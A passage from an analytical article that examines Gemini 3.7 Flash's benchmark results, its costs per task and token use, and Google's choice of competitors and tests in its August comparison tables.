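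Scores have risen quickly since August. Under Zapier's scoring, Google DeepMind lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 42.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. Before Gemini 4 Neon joined Zapier's leaderboard, Carbon held the top two places, at different thinking levels. Neon now leads or ties for the lead in four of the six business areas, so its overall score may be higher than Carbon's, but it can't be much above 58%, the average of the best scores in each area. Human resources has the lowest top score, at 43%.

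Neon also holds the record on Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, at 79.3%. It completes about 94% of the objectives, so most of the points it loses are for breaking guardrails.

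## Documents, office work and computer use: where gains were uneven

AutomationBench covers one kind of office work. On other tests of professional tasks and computer use, Gemini 3.7 Flash made some gains about as large and some very small ones, and it did slightly worse at reading charts. Google DeepMind lists these scores:

| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Muse Spark 1.2 |
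|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-2.0 | 33.8% | 47.9% | +14.1 points | not listed | 50.2% | not listed |
| GDP.pdf | 22.0% | 34.0% | +12.0 points | 28.0% | 24.7% | 16.0% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | 85.1% | 90.7% | +5.6 points | 90.1% | 85.2% | not listed |
| Agent's Last Exam | 24.2% | 26.3% | +2.1 points | 33.3% | 28.0% | not listed |
| CharXiv, no tools | 85.2% | 84.5% | −0.7 points | 77.0% | 85.9% | not listed |
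| CharXiv, with tools | 89.4% | 88.7% | −0.7 points | 88.3% | not listed | not listed |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1422 | 1525 | +103 | 1598 | 1578 | 1628 |

### Reading expert documents

GDP.pdf tests whether a model can answer a professional's question about a long document. Surge AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, had physicians, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals write the 100 tasks. Surge kept a task only if at least two leading models failed it in a way that mattered. The documents total 4,592 pages. An answer passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria, about 13 on average.

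In an example from Surge AI, a claims handler has photos of a house and a map of a hailstorm's path, and has to decide whether the storm damaged the roof. The models placed the house inside the storm's path although the map showed it outside. They also missed visible hail damage in the photos.

In Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, one wrong detail is enough to fail a task. For a medical task, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to name the subtypes of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, linked to mutations in a certain gene. Its answer met 10 of the 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype. In early results from Surge AI, the model met 73% of the criteria on average but passed only 14% of the tasks.

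Google's scores for its own models are much higher than the ones in Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard*. The figure for 3.8 Flash in Google's column comes from Google Cloud:

| Model | Google | Surge AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.0% | 14.0% | 8.0 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34.0% | 23.8% | 10.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.0% | 23.2% | 11.8 points |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 16.0% | 16.0% | none |

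Surge AI ran all three Gemini models at high thinking, their top setting, so a higher thinking level can't explain Google's scores. A different way of feeding in the documents or a different judge might explain them, but those usually matter less. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed both in its own version of the test, and its scores for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are within 2.5 points of Surge AI's. Gemini 4 Neon now leads the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 33.4%, still below Google's August score for 3.7 Flash.

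The gain is fairly reliable. It is 12.0 points in Google's table and 9.8 in Surge AI's. If each model had been tested on a separate random sample of 100 tasks, either gain would be a little under two standard errors. But both models were tested on the same tasks, so the uncertainty is probably smaller.

The lead over competitors is more doubtful. Google's score for Muse Spark 1.2 matches Surge AI's exactly, so Google probably took that score from Surge AI or Meta and compared it with its own, higher result for Gemini. On Surge AI's leaderboard, 3.7 Flash leads Muse Spark 1.2 by 7.8 points instead of 18. Sonnet 5 and Terra aren't on that leaderboard, but if their scores in Google's table also came from Surge AI's setup, both would be ahead of 3.7 Flash, at 28.0% and 24.7% against 23.8%.

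### Legal work

In Harvey LAB-AA, an agent reads the documents for a legal matter and writes what a law firm would need, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Harvey, a company that makes AI software for lawyers, built the 120 private tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test. In one published example, the agent reviews the contracts of a company up for sale and reports which restrict a change of ownership.

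The 90.7% score for 3.7 Flash is the share of grading criteria it met, not the share of tasks it completed. Google lists Sonnet 5 at 90.1%, which is the share of criteria it met in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Sonnet 5 met every criterion on only 5.0% of the tasks (6 of 120), and Claude Opus 4.8, which met 91.1% of the criteria, did so on 7.5%. Since 3.7 Flash falls between them on criteria, it probably met every criterion on fewer than one task in ten.

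The gain is still useful. According to Artificial Analysis, a typical task in the current version has 55 criteria. On such a task, 3.6 Flash would miss about eight and 3.7 Flash about five. A lawyer would have less to fix, but would still have to check the whole document to find the remaining problems.

3.7 Flash's 0.6-point lead over Sonnet 5 means little. When the test launched in July, its only judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which might slightly favour the style of other Gemini models, although Artificial Analysis had checked it against a panel of leading models and found it well calibrated. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the newer version, uses three judges from other companies and gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. It reports the share of tasks fully completed, and the top score is 20.8%, for OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2.

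### Work products compared side by side

GDPval-AA v2 rates finished work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI created the original GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field compares a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. For its version, Artificial Analysis uses 220 of the tasks and has language models judge the results instead.

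One task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to draw a stage plot for a touring band, a one-page diagram that shows each venue where the equipment goes. The drummer needs a monitor speaker in front and to one side, at about the 10 o'clock position. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, which each need their own connection box. The page must include icons, labels and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

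Many different drawings could be acceptable, so the test compares submissions with each other:

1. Each model works on the task alone, with tools for searching the web and running code. It has up to 250 turns and then submits its files.
2. Artificial Analysis pairs two models' submissions for the same task and hides the models' names.
3. A language model from a panel of judges reads the task and both submissions and picks the better one.
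4. After many comparisons, a statistical method like Code Arena's turns the results into ratings.

The usual Elo formula converts the ratings into expected win rates:

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected win rate of 3.7 Flash (1525) |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1628 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1598 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1578 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1422 | 64% |

3.7 Flash's 64% win rate against 3.6 Flash is a clear improvement, and larger than the 57% on Code Arena. But it still has the lowest rating of the four companies' models, because 3.6 Flash was so far behind. The 103-point gain closed two-thirds of the gap to Terra and half of the gap to Muse Spark 1.2.

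These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. The leading models on the current version have margins of error of 18 to 27 points. If the August ratings were about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be at most 38 points. 3.7 Flash trails Terra, the closest competitor, by 53 points.

One possible reason the Flash models were so far behind is that they do less work on each task. On Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis found that models that did more work generally completed more tasks. Sonnet 5 averaged 161 turns per task on that benchmark, the most of any model at launch. A model that keeps revising may produce a more thorough report or a tidier spreadsheet, and a judge comparing two acceptable submissions can reward that. Artificial Analysis hasn't published a test of this explanation for GDPval-AA.

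The test's main weakness is its choice of judges. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, criticised the benchmark's reliance on AI judges and its unclear human baseline. Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000 in June. Taken literally, 3.7 Flash's rating of 1525 means that it would beat human professionals in about 95% of comparisons, which is hard to believe of a model that fails two-thirds of GDP.pdf by Google's own count. AI judges may give too much credit for polish or miss mistakes that an expert would notice. This is a bigger problem for comparing the models with humans than for comparing the two Flash models with each other, because the judges assessed both models in the same way.

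Google's models have remained behind on this test. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the current version with 1866 points, and Google's best entry in the top 15 is Gemini 4 Carbon, in 14th place with 1733. (Artificial Analysis has changed the rating scale since August, so these numbers aren't comparable with 3.7 Flash's 1525.)

Artificial Analysis has another test of finished work, AA-Briefcase, based on business projects that last several weeks. The current version has 91 tasks, and the agent may have to search through thousands of files, including emails, Slack messages and interview transcripts. Judges compare each submission with another model's, once for analysis and once for presentation. They also check it against a list of criteria, including requirements hidden across the source files. The final rating combines all three results.

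In Artificial Analysis's launch tests, 3.7 Flash scored 1132 on AA-Briefcase, 169 points more than 3.6 Flash. On an ordinary Elo scale, that lead would mean an expected win rate of 73%, but this is only a rough guide here because part of the rating comes from the list of criteria rather than from direct comparisons. 3.7 Flash ranked just above MiniMax-M3, so on this test too, it remained some way behind the best models despite a large gain.

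### Five correct answers out of five

3.7 Flash came first on AA-AnalystAgent, as it did on AutomationBench-AA, another office test. AA-AnalystAgent has 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, on subjects such as trade statistics, health spending and company finances. The agent runs Python code to work out each answer, which is usually a single number or label. A language model then marks it right or wrong against a reference answer.

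Each model attempts every question five times. The main score, pass^5, is the share of questions it answers correctly all five times. Pass@1 averages single attempts, so a question that a model gets right four times out of five counts as 80% towards pass@1 but zero towards pass^5. Pass^5 suits someone who wants to use an answer without checking it.

3.7 Flash scored 60% on pass^5, or 48 of the 80 questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, its pass@1 is 70.5%, or 282 of 400 attempts. If it had the same 70.5% chance on every question, its expected pass^5 would be much lower:

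0.705⁵ ≈ 0.174, or about 17%

The actual score is far higher because the model's correct answers are concentrated on certain questions. The 48 questions it always got right account for 240 correct answers. On the other 32, it was right in only 42 of 160 attempts, or 26%. So the model is consistent on most of the questions it can answer and unreliable on the rest, and a user can't easily tell in advance which kind they have.

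The previous best score, in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), was 54% for Claude Opus 5. The test has 80 questions, so 3.7 Flash's 6-point lead is about five questions and could be luck. Its 60% is a strong result, but Artificial Analysis gave no score for 3.6 Flash in its launch post for 3.7 Flash, so the result isn't evidence of a gain over 3.6 Flash.

Gemini 3.7 Flash remains near the top of AA-AnalystAgent. GPT-6.2 Astra now leads on pass^5 with 62.5%, only two questions ahead of 3.7 Flash. On pass@1, 3.7 Flash is still third, behind two small models from Thinking Machines, Inkling 2 Small and Inkling 2 Mini. Inkling 2 Mini scores only 20 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, so a model can score high on AA-AnalystAgent without being strong in general.

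### Operating a computer and reading charts

Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 14.1 points on OSWorld-2.0, which measures how well an agent operates a computer. It gained only 2.1 points on Agent's Last Exam, which consists of desktop tasks that involve images as well as text.

Google's model card doesn't give the number of tasks in OSWorld-2.0 or Agent's Last Exam. The gain on OSWorld-2.0 is probably real, because it would be about two standard errors even if the test had only 100 tasks. 3.7 Flash is within 2.3 points of Terra on that test, whereas 3.6 Flash was 16.4 points behind. The 2.1-point gain on Agent's Last Exam may be chance, because the test would need about 3,400 tasks for that gain to reach two standard errors. 3.7 Flash remains 7 points behind Sonnet 5 there.

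CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about complex charts. Google's table reports results on its reasoning questions, which require a model to combine several pieces of information. 3.7 Flash scored 0.7 points below 3.6 Flash on these, both with and without tools.

A 0.7-point fall is almost certainly not meaningful. If each model had answered a separate random draw of questions, the test would need about 21,000 questions for a fall that small to reach two standard errors. Both models answered the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but even if their results differed on only 5% of the questions, the test would need about 4,000. AutomationBench, one of the larger tests in Google's table, has 657 tasks.

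The second fall adds little evidence, because the two results probably come from the same charts. 3.8 Flash then scored 86.2%, above both earlier models. Judging by the CharXiv scores, 3.7 Flash was probably about as good at charts as 3.6 Flash. That is some evidence against a broad improvement in visual reasoning, which should have raised the scores.

### What the larger gains have in common

Artificial Analysis attributes most of 3.7 Flash's 4-point rise on its overall index to agentic tests. This suggests that the model improved mainly at multi-step tasks with tools, which would explain the gains on AutomationBench, OSWorld-2.0 and AA-Briefcase. It would also explain why scores changed little on CharXiv and on HLE-Verified, a test of expert knowledge where 3.7 Flash gained 2.4 points.

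But several results don't fit this pattern. GDP.pdf requires a single answer, and Artificial Analysis gives models no tools for it, yet 3.7 Flash improved a lot by both Google's and Surge AI's figures. Agent's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro both use agents, but 3.7 Flash gained only about 2 points on each. It gained 3 points on τ³-Banking, where an agent handles customer-support cases for a financial company. On CharXiv, its score fell as much with tools as without them.

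Task length explains some of the pattern, since AA-Briefcase and DeepSWE both have long tasks and large gains. It doesn't explain the gain on GDP.pdf, where the documents are long but each task has only one step.

Another hypothesis is that 3.7 Flash improved most where answers are easy to check, since developers can train a model on such tasks automatically. AutomationBench fits this well, but 3.7 Flash also gained on GDPval-AA and Code Arena, which have no answer key, and gained nothing on chart questions, which usually have definite answers.

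3.7 Flash may overlook fewer requirements than 3.6 Flash. This explanation fits the results best, and the programming tests also suggested it. A task has about 13 criteria on GDP.pdf, 18 checks on AutomationBench and 55 criteria on Harvey LAB-AA, while a chart question typically asks for one thing. GDP.pdf and AutomationBench also share DeepSWE's all-or-nothing scoring, which magnifies the effect of missing slightly fewer requirements. τ³-Banking and Agent's Last Exam may be exceptions, depending on how many requirements their tasks have.

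Neither Google nor Artificial Analysis tested any of these hypotheses in its launch material. The last one can be tested fairly directly with GDP.pdf, because Artificial Analysis also records the share of criteria each answer meets. The gain would look like greater care if 3.7 Flash met only a few more criteria per task than 3.6 Flash across many kinds of documents, and more like a new ability if it went from failing most criteria to meeting all of them on certain kinds.

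## What the gain cost in tokens, money and time

A model may overlook fewer requirements simply because it spends longer on each task. Google's launch announcement suggests this is true of 3.7 Flash. Google wrote that the model "thinks more diligently" and puts more effort into planning and tool calls. That effort uses tokens that customers pay for.

### What Google disclosed about the change

Google DeepMind says 3.7 Flash has "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation". It refers readers to the 3.6 Flash model card for the architecture, training data and hardware, and in that card it refers them to the one for 3.5 Flash. So Google's public account of how it trained these models has barely changed since May.

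More post-training, perhaps with rewards for finishing multi-step tasks, is still the most likely explanation. But Google hasn't published the method, and "algorithmic improvements" could also include letting the model reason for longer at each thinking level. That would raise both scores and token use without improving the model's performance at a given number of tokens. Comparing the two models at equal cost helps tell these explanations apart.

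### What moved the Intelligence Index

The most useful cost figures come from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 4.1.1 is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. Three use agents (GDPval-AA v2, τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1), and the other six cover scientific programming, expert knowledge, graduate-level science, physics research, factual recall and long documents. The index includes none of the five benchmarks in Google's announcement, so it is a partly separate check on the improvement.

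Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 on the index, up from 52 for 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis attributed the rise mainly to the three agentic tests. If all nine tests had equal weight, the gains of 3 points on τ³-Banking and 8 on Terminal-Bench would account for about 1.2 of the 4 points. The rest must have come from GDPval-AA, heavier weights on the agentic tests or small gains elsewhere.

Index scores from different months aren't always comparable. Artificial Analysis gave 3.6 Flash 50 in July and 52 in August, so it must have revised the index or repeated some runs. After a later, larger revision, its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Gemini 3.7 Flash (High)* gives 3.7 Flash (High) a score of 39, compared with 56 in August.

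### Half of which price?

Google charges separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and the tokens it writes (output), and it counts the model's reasoning as output. These were the prices per million tokens in August:

| Model | Input | Output | Later price (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 from 1 January 2027 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.50 / $7.50 from 1 January 2027 |
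| Muse Spark 1.2 | $1.25 | $4.25 | no change announced in Google's table |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 / $15.00 from September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 | no change announced in Google's table |

Google advertised the introductory price of 3.7 Flash as "half the original 3.6 Flash cost". This is accurate for the July launch price of 3.6 Flash, which was $1.50 and $7.50, but Google gave the older model the same discount and listed identical rates for both in August. Techzine's *Google Gemini 3.7 Flash gets stronger in development* described the new model as "temporarily half the price" of its predecessor, which would mislead anyone choosing between them that month. Google Cloud's developer guide lists 3.7 Flash in the "exact same price tier" as 3.6 Flash.

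TinyFish's *What gets built at half price* concludes that because the two models have equal prices, the decision to switch depends on capability, not cost. That would be true only if both models used the same number of tokens.

### At equal prices, the new model costs more per task

To find the cost per task, Artificial Analysis prices all the tokens a model uses on each test, divides by the number of tasks and then averages the results using the index's weights. At high thinking and the introductory price, 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task, which Artificial Analysis called 30% less than 3.6 Flash. The older model must then have cost about $0.57:

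$0.40 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ $0.57

Artificial Analysis doesn't state which price it used for 3.6 Flash, but it was almost certainly the list price. In July it measured $0.50 per task at list price. If the later figure of $0.57 were the discounted cost, the list-price cost would have risen to $1.14 in three weeks without a new model.

So the 30% saving comes entirely from comparing a discounted price with an undiscounted one. At the same price, 3.7 Flash costs 40% more:

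| Model, high thinking | Introductory price | List price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about $0.29 | about $0.57 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote an estimated 45% more output tokens per task than 3.6 Flash. This estimate comes from multiplying the time per task by the output speed. In July, 3.6 Flash took 1.3 minutes per task at 304 tokens per second, or about 24,000 tokens, and the same method gives 35,000 for 3.7 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) puts 3.8 Flash at 48,000 tokens per task, 30% more than its predecessor, which implies a similar figure of about 37,000 for 3.7 Flash. The method also gives 12,600 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, close to the 13,000 that Artificial Analysis reported.

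Total token counts are less helpful because they come from different versions of the index. An article for Velokey, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that 3.6 Flash generated 59 million output tokens over the whole index in July. Artificial Analysis lists 100 million for 3.7 Flash on the later version, which has different tests that may need longer answers.

The increase may be smaller. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that 3.8 Flash at low thinking cost $0.24 per task, 30% less than 3.6 Flash at high. That implies about $0.34 for 3.6 Flash, which matches neither the list-price cost nor the discounted cost in the table above. Artificial Analysis may have rerun the model or changed its calculation. If $0.34 is the right discounted cost, 3.7 Flash costs only about 17% more per task than 3.6 Flash. The true increase is probably between 17% and 40%.

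### Why extra steps are expensive

At $3.75 per million, 37,000 output tokens cost about $0.14, roughly a third of the $0.40 total. Most of the rest is for input tokens, because an agent rereads the task history at every step.

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads a total of 930,000 tokens over 30 steps. Google charges a tenth of the input price for text it has cached (kept from an earlier request), so if every repeated token is cached, reading them all costs about $0.11. Doubling the number of steps to 60 raises the total to 3.66 million tokens and more than triples the cost, to about $0.36.

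This can make extra effort in tool calls more expensive than the same effort in a single long answer. From 3.7 to 3.8 Flash, for example, output tokens rose by 30%, but the cost per task rose by about 40%, partly because the newer model took more turns on agentic tests.

### How much of the gain remains at equal cost

Artificial Analysis ran 3.7 Flash at all three thinking levels. Its September post confirms that the score of 52 for 3.6 Flash came from high thinking. The costs below use the introductory price:

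| Model | Thinking level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 59 | $0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 57 | $0.41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | High | 56 | $0.40 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Medium | 53 | $0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 52 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | High | 52 | $0.29 to $0.34 (estimated) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Low | 51 | not given |

At medium thinking, 3.7 Flash scored one point higher than 3.6 Flash did at high thinking, and it cost less. A one-point lead is too small to mean much, but matching the older model's score for less money is an improvement that longer thinking alone would not produce.

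If both models cost the same, the four-point gain over 3.6 Flash would shrink to roughly 1.5 to 3 points. This estimate assumes a straight line between the medium and high results for 3.7 Flash, which gives a score of about 53.6 at $0.29 and 54.7 at $0.34. The remaining 1 to 2.5 points would come from using more tokens. The scores are rounded and the real curve may not be straight, but it seems likely that Google improved the model and also let it use more tokens.

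Most of 3.8 Flash's three-point gain on the index, by contrast, came from spending more. Its low and medium results are close to the line for 3.7 Flash, so it scored hardly any better for the same money. Google Cloud acknowledged the higher token use in its guide to 3.8 Flash and suggested 3.7 Flash to developers who wanted to save on computing.

3.7 Flash uses medium thinking by default, and at that level it scored 53, not 56. Google also removed the fourth thinking level that 3.6 Flash had, "minimal", which was for tasks that need hardly any reasoning. Developers who used it have to move up to low on 3.7 Flash.

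### The cost of a successful attempt

An agent that costs more per attempt can still be cheaper if it fails less often. Suppose a user runs an agent again until it succeeds. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is

*c* / *p*

Gemini 3.7 Flash costs less per solved task than 3.6 Flash if its success rate rose by a larger percentage than its cost per attempt. The success rate rose by 33% on DeepSWE and 79% on AutomationBench. If the cost per attempt on those tests rose by 17% to 40%, as it did on the index, a solved DeepSWE task would cost between 12% less and 5% more than with 3.6 Flash, and a completed AutomationBench task would cost 22% to 35% less.

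The calculation assumes that each retry has the same chance of success, but some tasks are too hard for the model no matter how many times it tries. It also assumes that the user can spot a failure for free. Checking an agent's work usually takes several minutes of a person's time, which costs far more than forty cents, so for most businesses the higher success rate probably matters more than the token bill.

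Actual costs on DeepSWE would be better than figures borrowed from the index, but Google's announcement and model card don't include them for any of the five models. Datacurve's leaderboard data allow such comparisons for the models it includes. Epoch AI's export of those data lists the average cost, output tokens and number of steps for each configuration.

### Speed

Gemini 3.7 Flash generated about 340 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis' launch tests, 12% faster than 3.6 Flash in July. But it also generated more tokens, so the average task took 1.7 minutes, up from 1.3.

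Later figures cast doubt on that slowdown. In September, Artificial Analysis listed 3.7 Flash at 2.2 minutes per task, perhaps because Google's servers had become busier. The same post listed 3.8 Flash with low thinking at 0.8 minutes, roughly a third of 3.6 Flash's time, which implies about 2.4 minutes for 3.6 Flash, slightly more than for 3.7 Flash. The two models probably take about the same time.

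The advantage over Terra is clearer. 3.7 Flash produced tokens nearly three times as fast as Terra, which took 3.3 minutes per task in the September figures. Akash Network, which sells computing power, says Flash models in general produce output about three times as fast as Sonnet 5.

### What the rivals cost per task

Muse Spark 1.2 also cost $0.40 per index task and scored one point higher than 3.7 Flash. Terra cost $0.53. Artificial Analysis gave no cost for Sonnet 5 in its posts on 3.7 and 3.8 Flash.

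These comparisons depend heavily on Google's discount. At list price, 3.7 Flash would cost about $0.80 per task, twice as much as Muse Spark 1.2 and about 50% more than Terra, if their prices stayed the same. Its price per token would still be lower than Terra's but higher than Muse Spark 1.2's.

Price per token can also be a poor guide to what programming work costs. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI measured an average of $0.40 and three minutes per task for Terra, and $0.55 and eight minutes for Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark costs about a third as much as Terra per output token, but it apparently used nearly four times as many tokens in total, and it solved fewer of the tasks.

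### Prices since August

Google hasn't changed the price of 3.7 Flash since its release. In late November, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* still listed introductory rates for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash that apply until 31 December. But developers who request 3.7 Flash through the Gemini API now get 3.8 Flash. The price per token is the same, but a typical index task at high thinking now costs them about $0.58 instead of $0.40.

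From January, the older Flash models will cost as much as the current one, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for which Google charges $1.50 (input) and $7.50 (output) per million tokens. Cached input is cheaper on Hydrogen, at $0.075 per million tokens, half the January price for 3.7 Flash. This favours Hydrogen for agents that read a long history at every step.

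## How Gemini 3.7 Flash compared with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Spark 1.2

Gemini 3.7 Flash beat Claude Sonnet 5 on most of the tests in Google's August table and was roughly level with GPT-5.6 Terra. The table covers 18 benchmarks in 20 rows, because CharXiv and BioMysteryBench (a test of bioinformatics research) have two rows each. Some models have no score in some rows. In the rows where both models have one, Google DeepMind's figures give this tally:

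| Competitor | Shared rows | 3.6 Flash ahead | 3.7 Flash ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19 | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19 | 3 | 10 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The August release moved Google from clearly behind Sonnet 5 to clearly ahead of it, at least on the tests Google chose. It also moved Google from far behind Terra to nearly tied with it.

A tally like this counts a lead of 0.3 points the same as a lead of 19.7. 3.7 Flash is within one point of Sonnet 5 in six rows and leads in 11 of the other 13. It is within one point of Terra in two rows and leads in 9 of the other 17. The rows also overlap a little, because the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index includes GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which also have their own rows.

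SiliconANGLE reported that 3.7 Flash outperformed comparable models from Anthropic and OpenAI on nine benchmarks, which is also the number on which it has the highest score of all five models. A more generous count gives 11 of 18 by adding CharXiv with tools, where Sonnet 5 is the only competitor with a score, and BioMysteryBench, where 3.7 Flash beats Terra on one half and Sonnet 5 on the other. The text of Google's announcement compares 3.7 Flash only with 3.6 Flash, so any count has to come from the table.

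The comparison with Muse Spark 1.2 is much less informative, because 14 of its 20 cells are blank. Muse Spark leads on the Intelligence Index and GDPval-AA, the two broadest of the six tests it shares with 3.7 Flash. Google may not have had time to run many tests on Muse Spark 1.2, which was very new. Techzine was still writing about version 1.1 when GPT-5.6 came out in July.

### Where each model was ahead

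GPT-5.6 Terra was ahead on most of the long agent tasks: DeepSWE, both versions of Terminal-Bench, OSWorld-2.0, Agent's Last Exam and GDPval-AA. The main exception was AutomationBench, which also requires an agent to take many steps and which Gemini 3.7 Flash won by 6.8 points. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also ahead on web pages, expert documents, legal work, long videos and long inputs.

These are the rows that the earlier comparisons have mostly left out:

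| Test | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench (long videos) | 84.2% | 85.4% | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| GDM-MRCR v2 (long inputs) | 91.8% | 97.0% | 81.5% | 93.5% |
| HLE-Verified (expert knowledge) | 51.2% | 53.6% | 31.0% | 51.1% |
| BioMysteryBench, solvable by humans | 80.6% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| BioMysteryBench, difficult for humans | 41.2% | 43.5% | 34.1% | 49.4% |
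| LABBench2 (biology research) | 76.1% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% |

3.6 Flash already scored higher than either competitor on LVBench and HLE-Verified, so those leads are weak evidence of what the August release improved. The biology results are more informative. 3.7 Flash gained about 6 points on LABBench2 and on the easier half of BioMysteryBench, enough to pass Terra on both, but it gained only 2.3 points on the harder half, where Terra stayed well ahead.

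*A Flash model just landed at #3*, an issue of The Aggregate Digest (2026), found a similar pattern. The newsletter combines many leaderboards into one rating and calculates the score a model with that rating would normally get on each. Gemini 3.7 Flash beat its expected score by the most on the long-input test. It fell furthest short on measures from Agent Arena, including recovery from failed commands, and also scored below expectations on Agent's Last Exam. The newsletter concluded that the model's third-place rank was not due to sustained agent work.

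This can be consistent with Artificial Analysis' finding that agentic tests drove most of the improvement on its index, because a model can improve most at what it does worst, and 3.6 Flash was far behind on agent tasks. The newsletter's ranking is also shaky, because it used 65 leaderboards for 3.7 Flash and 220 for Claude Opus 5, the top four models were within five points of each other, and the next issue's headline had 3.7 Flash in first place.

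The four companies' models score almost the same on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gave 57 to both Terra and Muse Spark 1.2 and 56 to 3.7 Flash, and Google lists Sonnet 5 at 55. Sonnet 5 led 3.6 Flash by only 3 points on that index, but its lead was much larger on the Vals Index. Vals AI's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) reports a Vals Index score of 68.61% for that model, about 13 points more than 3.6 Flash scored three weeks later. 3.7 Flash would have needed an unusually large gain over 3.6 Flash to catch Sonnet 5 there.

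### GPT-5.6 Luna and the change of competitors

Google's July table compared 3.6 Flash with Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5. In August, Google kept Sonnet 5 and replaced the other two with Terra and Muse Spark 1.2.

Luna's absence matters because Luna had already outscored 3.7 Flash on DeepSWE, a test Google highlighted in its announcement. Google DeepMind listed Luna at 67% in July, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives 67.2%. A month later, 3.7 Flash scored 65.3%. OpenAI sells Luna as its fastest and most affordable model, and at its July price, Luna is cheaper per token than 3.7 Flash will be when Google's discount ends.

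Still, Google would have gained more than it lost by keeping Luna. These are the tests in the August table for which Google's July card or OpenAI's launch post gives a comparable Luna score:

| Test | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 65.3% | 67.2% | Luna |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1525 | 1584 | Luna |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.8% | 84.7% | Gemini |
| OSWorld-2.0 | 47.9% | 45.6% | Gemini |
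| CharXiv, no tools | 84.5% | 82.7% | Gemini |
| GDP.pdf | 34.0% | 22.7% | Gemini |
| AutomationBench | 30.4% | 14.9% | Gemini |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | 97.0% | 74.8% | Gemini |

Luna's lead on DeepSWE is about two tasks out of 113, well within the margin of error. Terra scored higher than Luna on all eight tests and costs twice as much, so replacing Luna with Terra made the comparison less favorable to Google on scores but more favorable on price.

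There is also a reasonable case that Terra is the better match. OpenAI describes Sol as its flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the most cost-efficient, and Techzine likened Terra to Anthropic's Sonnet models. The July table had put Anthropic's middle model next to OpenAI's smallest. The difficulty is that Flash doesn't fit neatly into either tier. Its standard price is between Luna's and Terra's, and well below Sonnet 5's. (In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a note dated 10 August makes the $2 and $10 price permanent, so the rise to $3 and $15 planned for September never happened.)

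Leaving Grok 4.5 out of the comparison hid very little, because 3.7 Flash beats Grok 4.5's July scores on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1, CharXiv and long inputs, and trails it by 10 Elo points on GDPval-AA. Grok 4.5 was also out of date, since The Aggregate Digest had added Grok 4.6 to its rankings by the day after 3.7 Flash launched.

### The change of benchmarks

The July table had eight benchmarks. Google kept five of them in August, dropped SWE-Bench Pro and MLE-Bench (a test of machine learning engineering), and replaced OSWorld-Verified with OSWorld-2.0. It also added 12 more.

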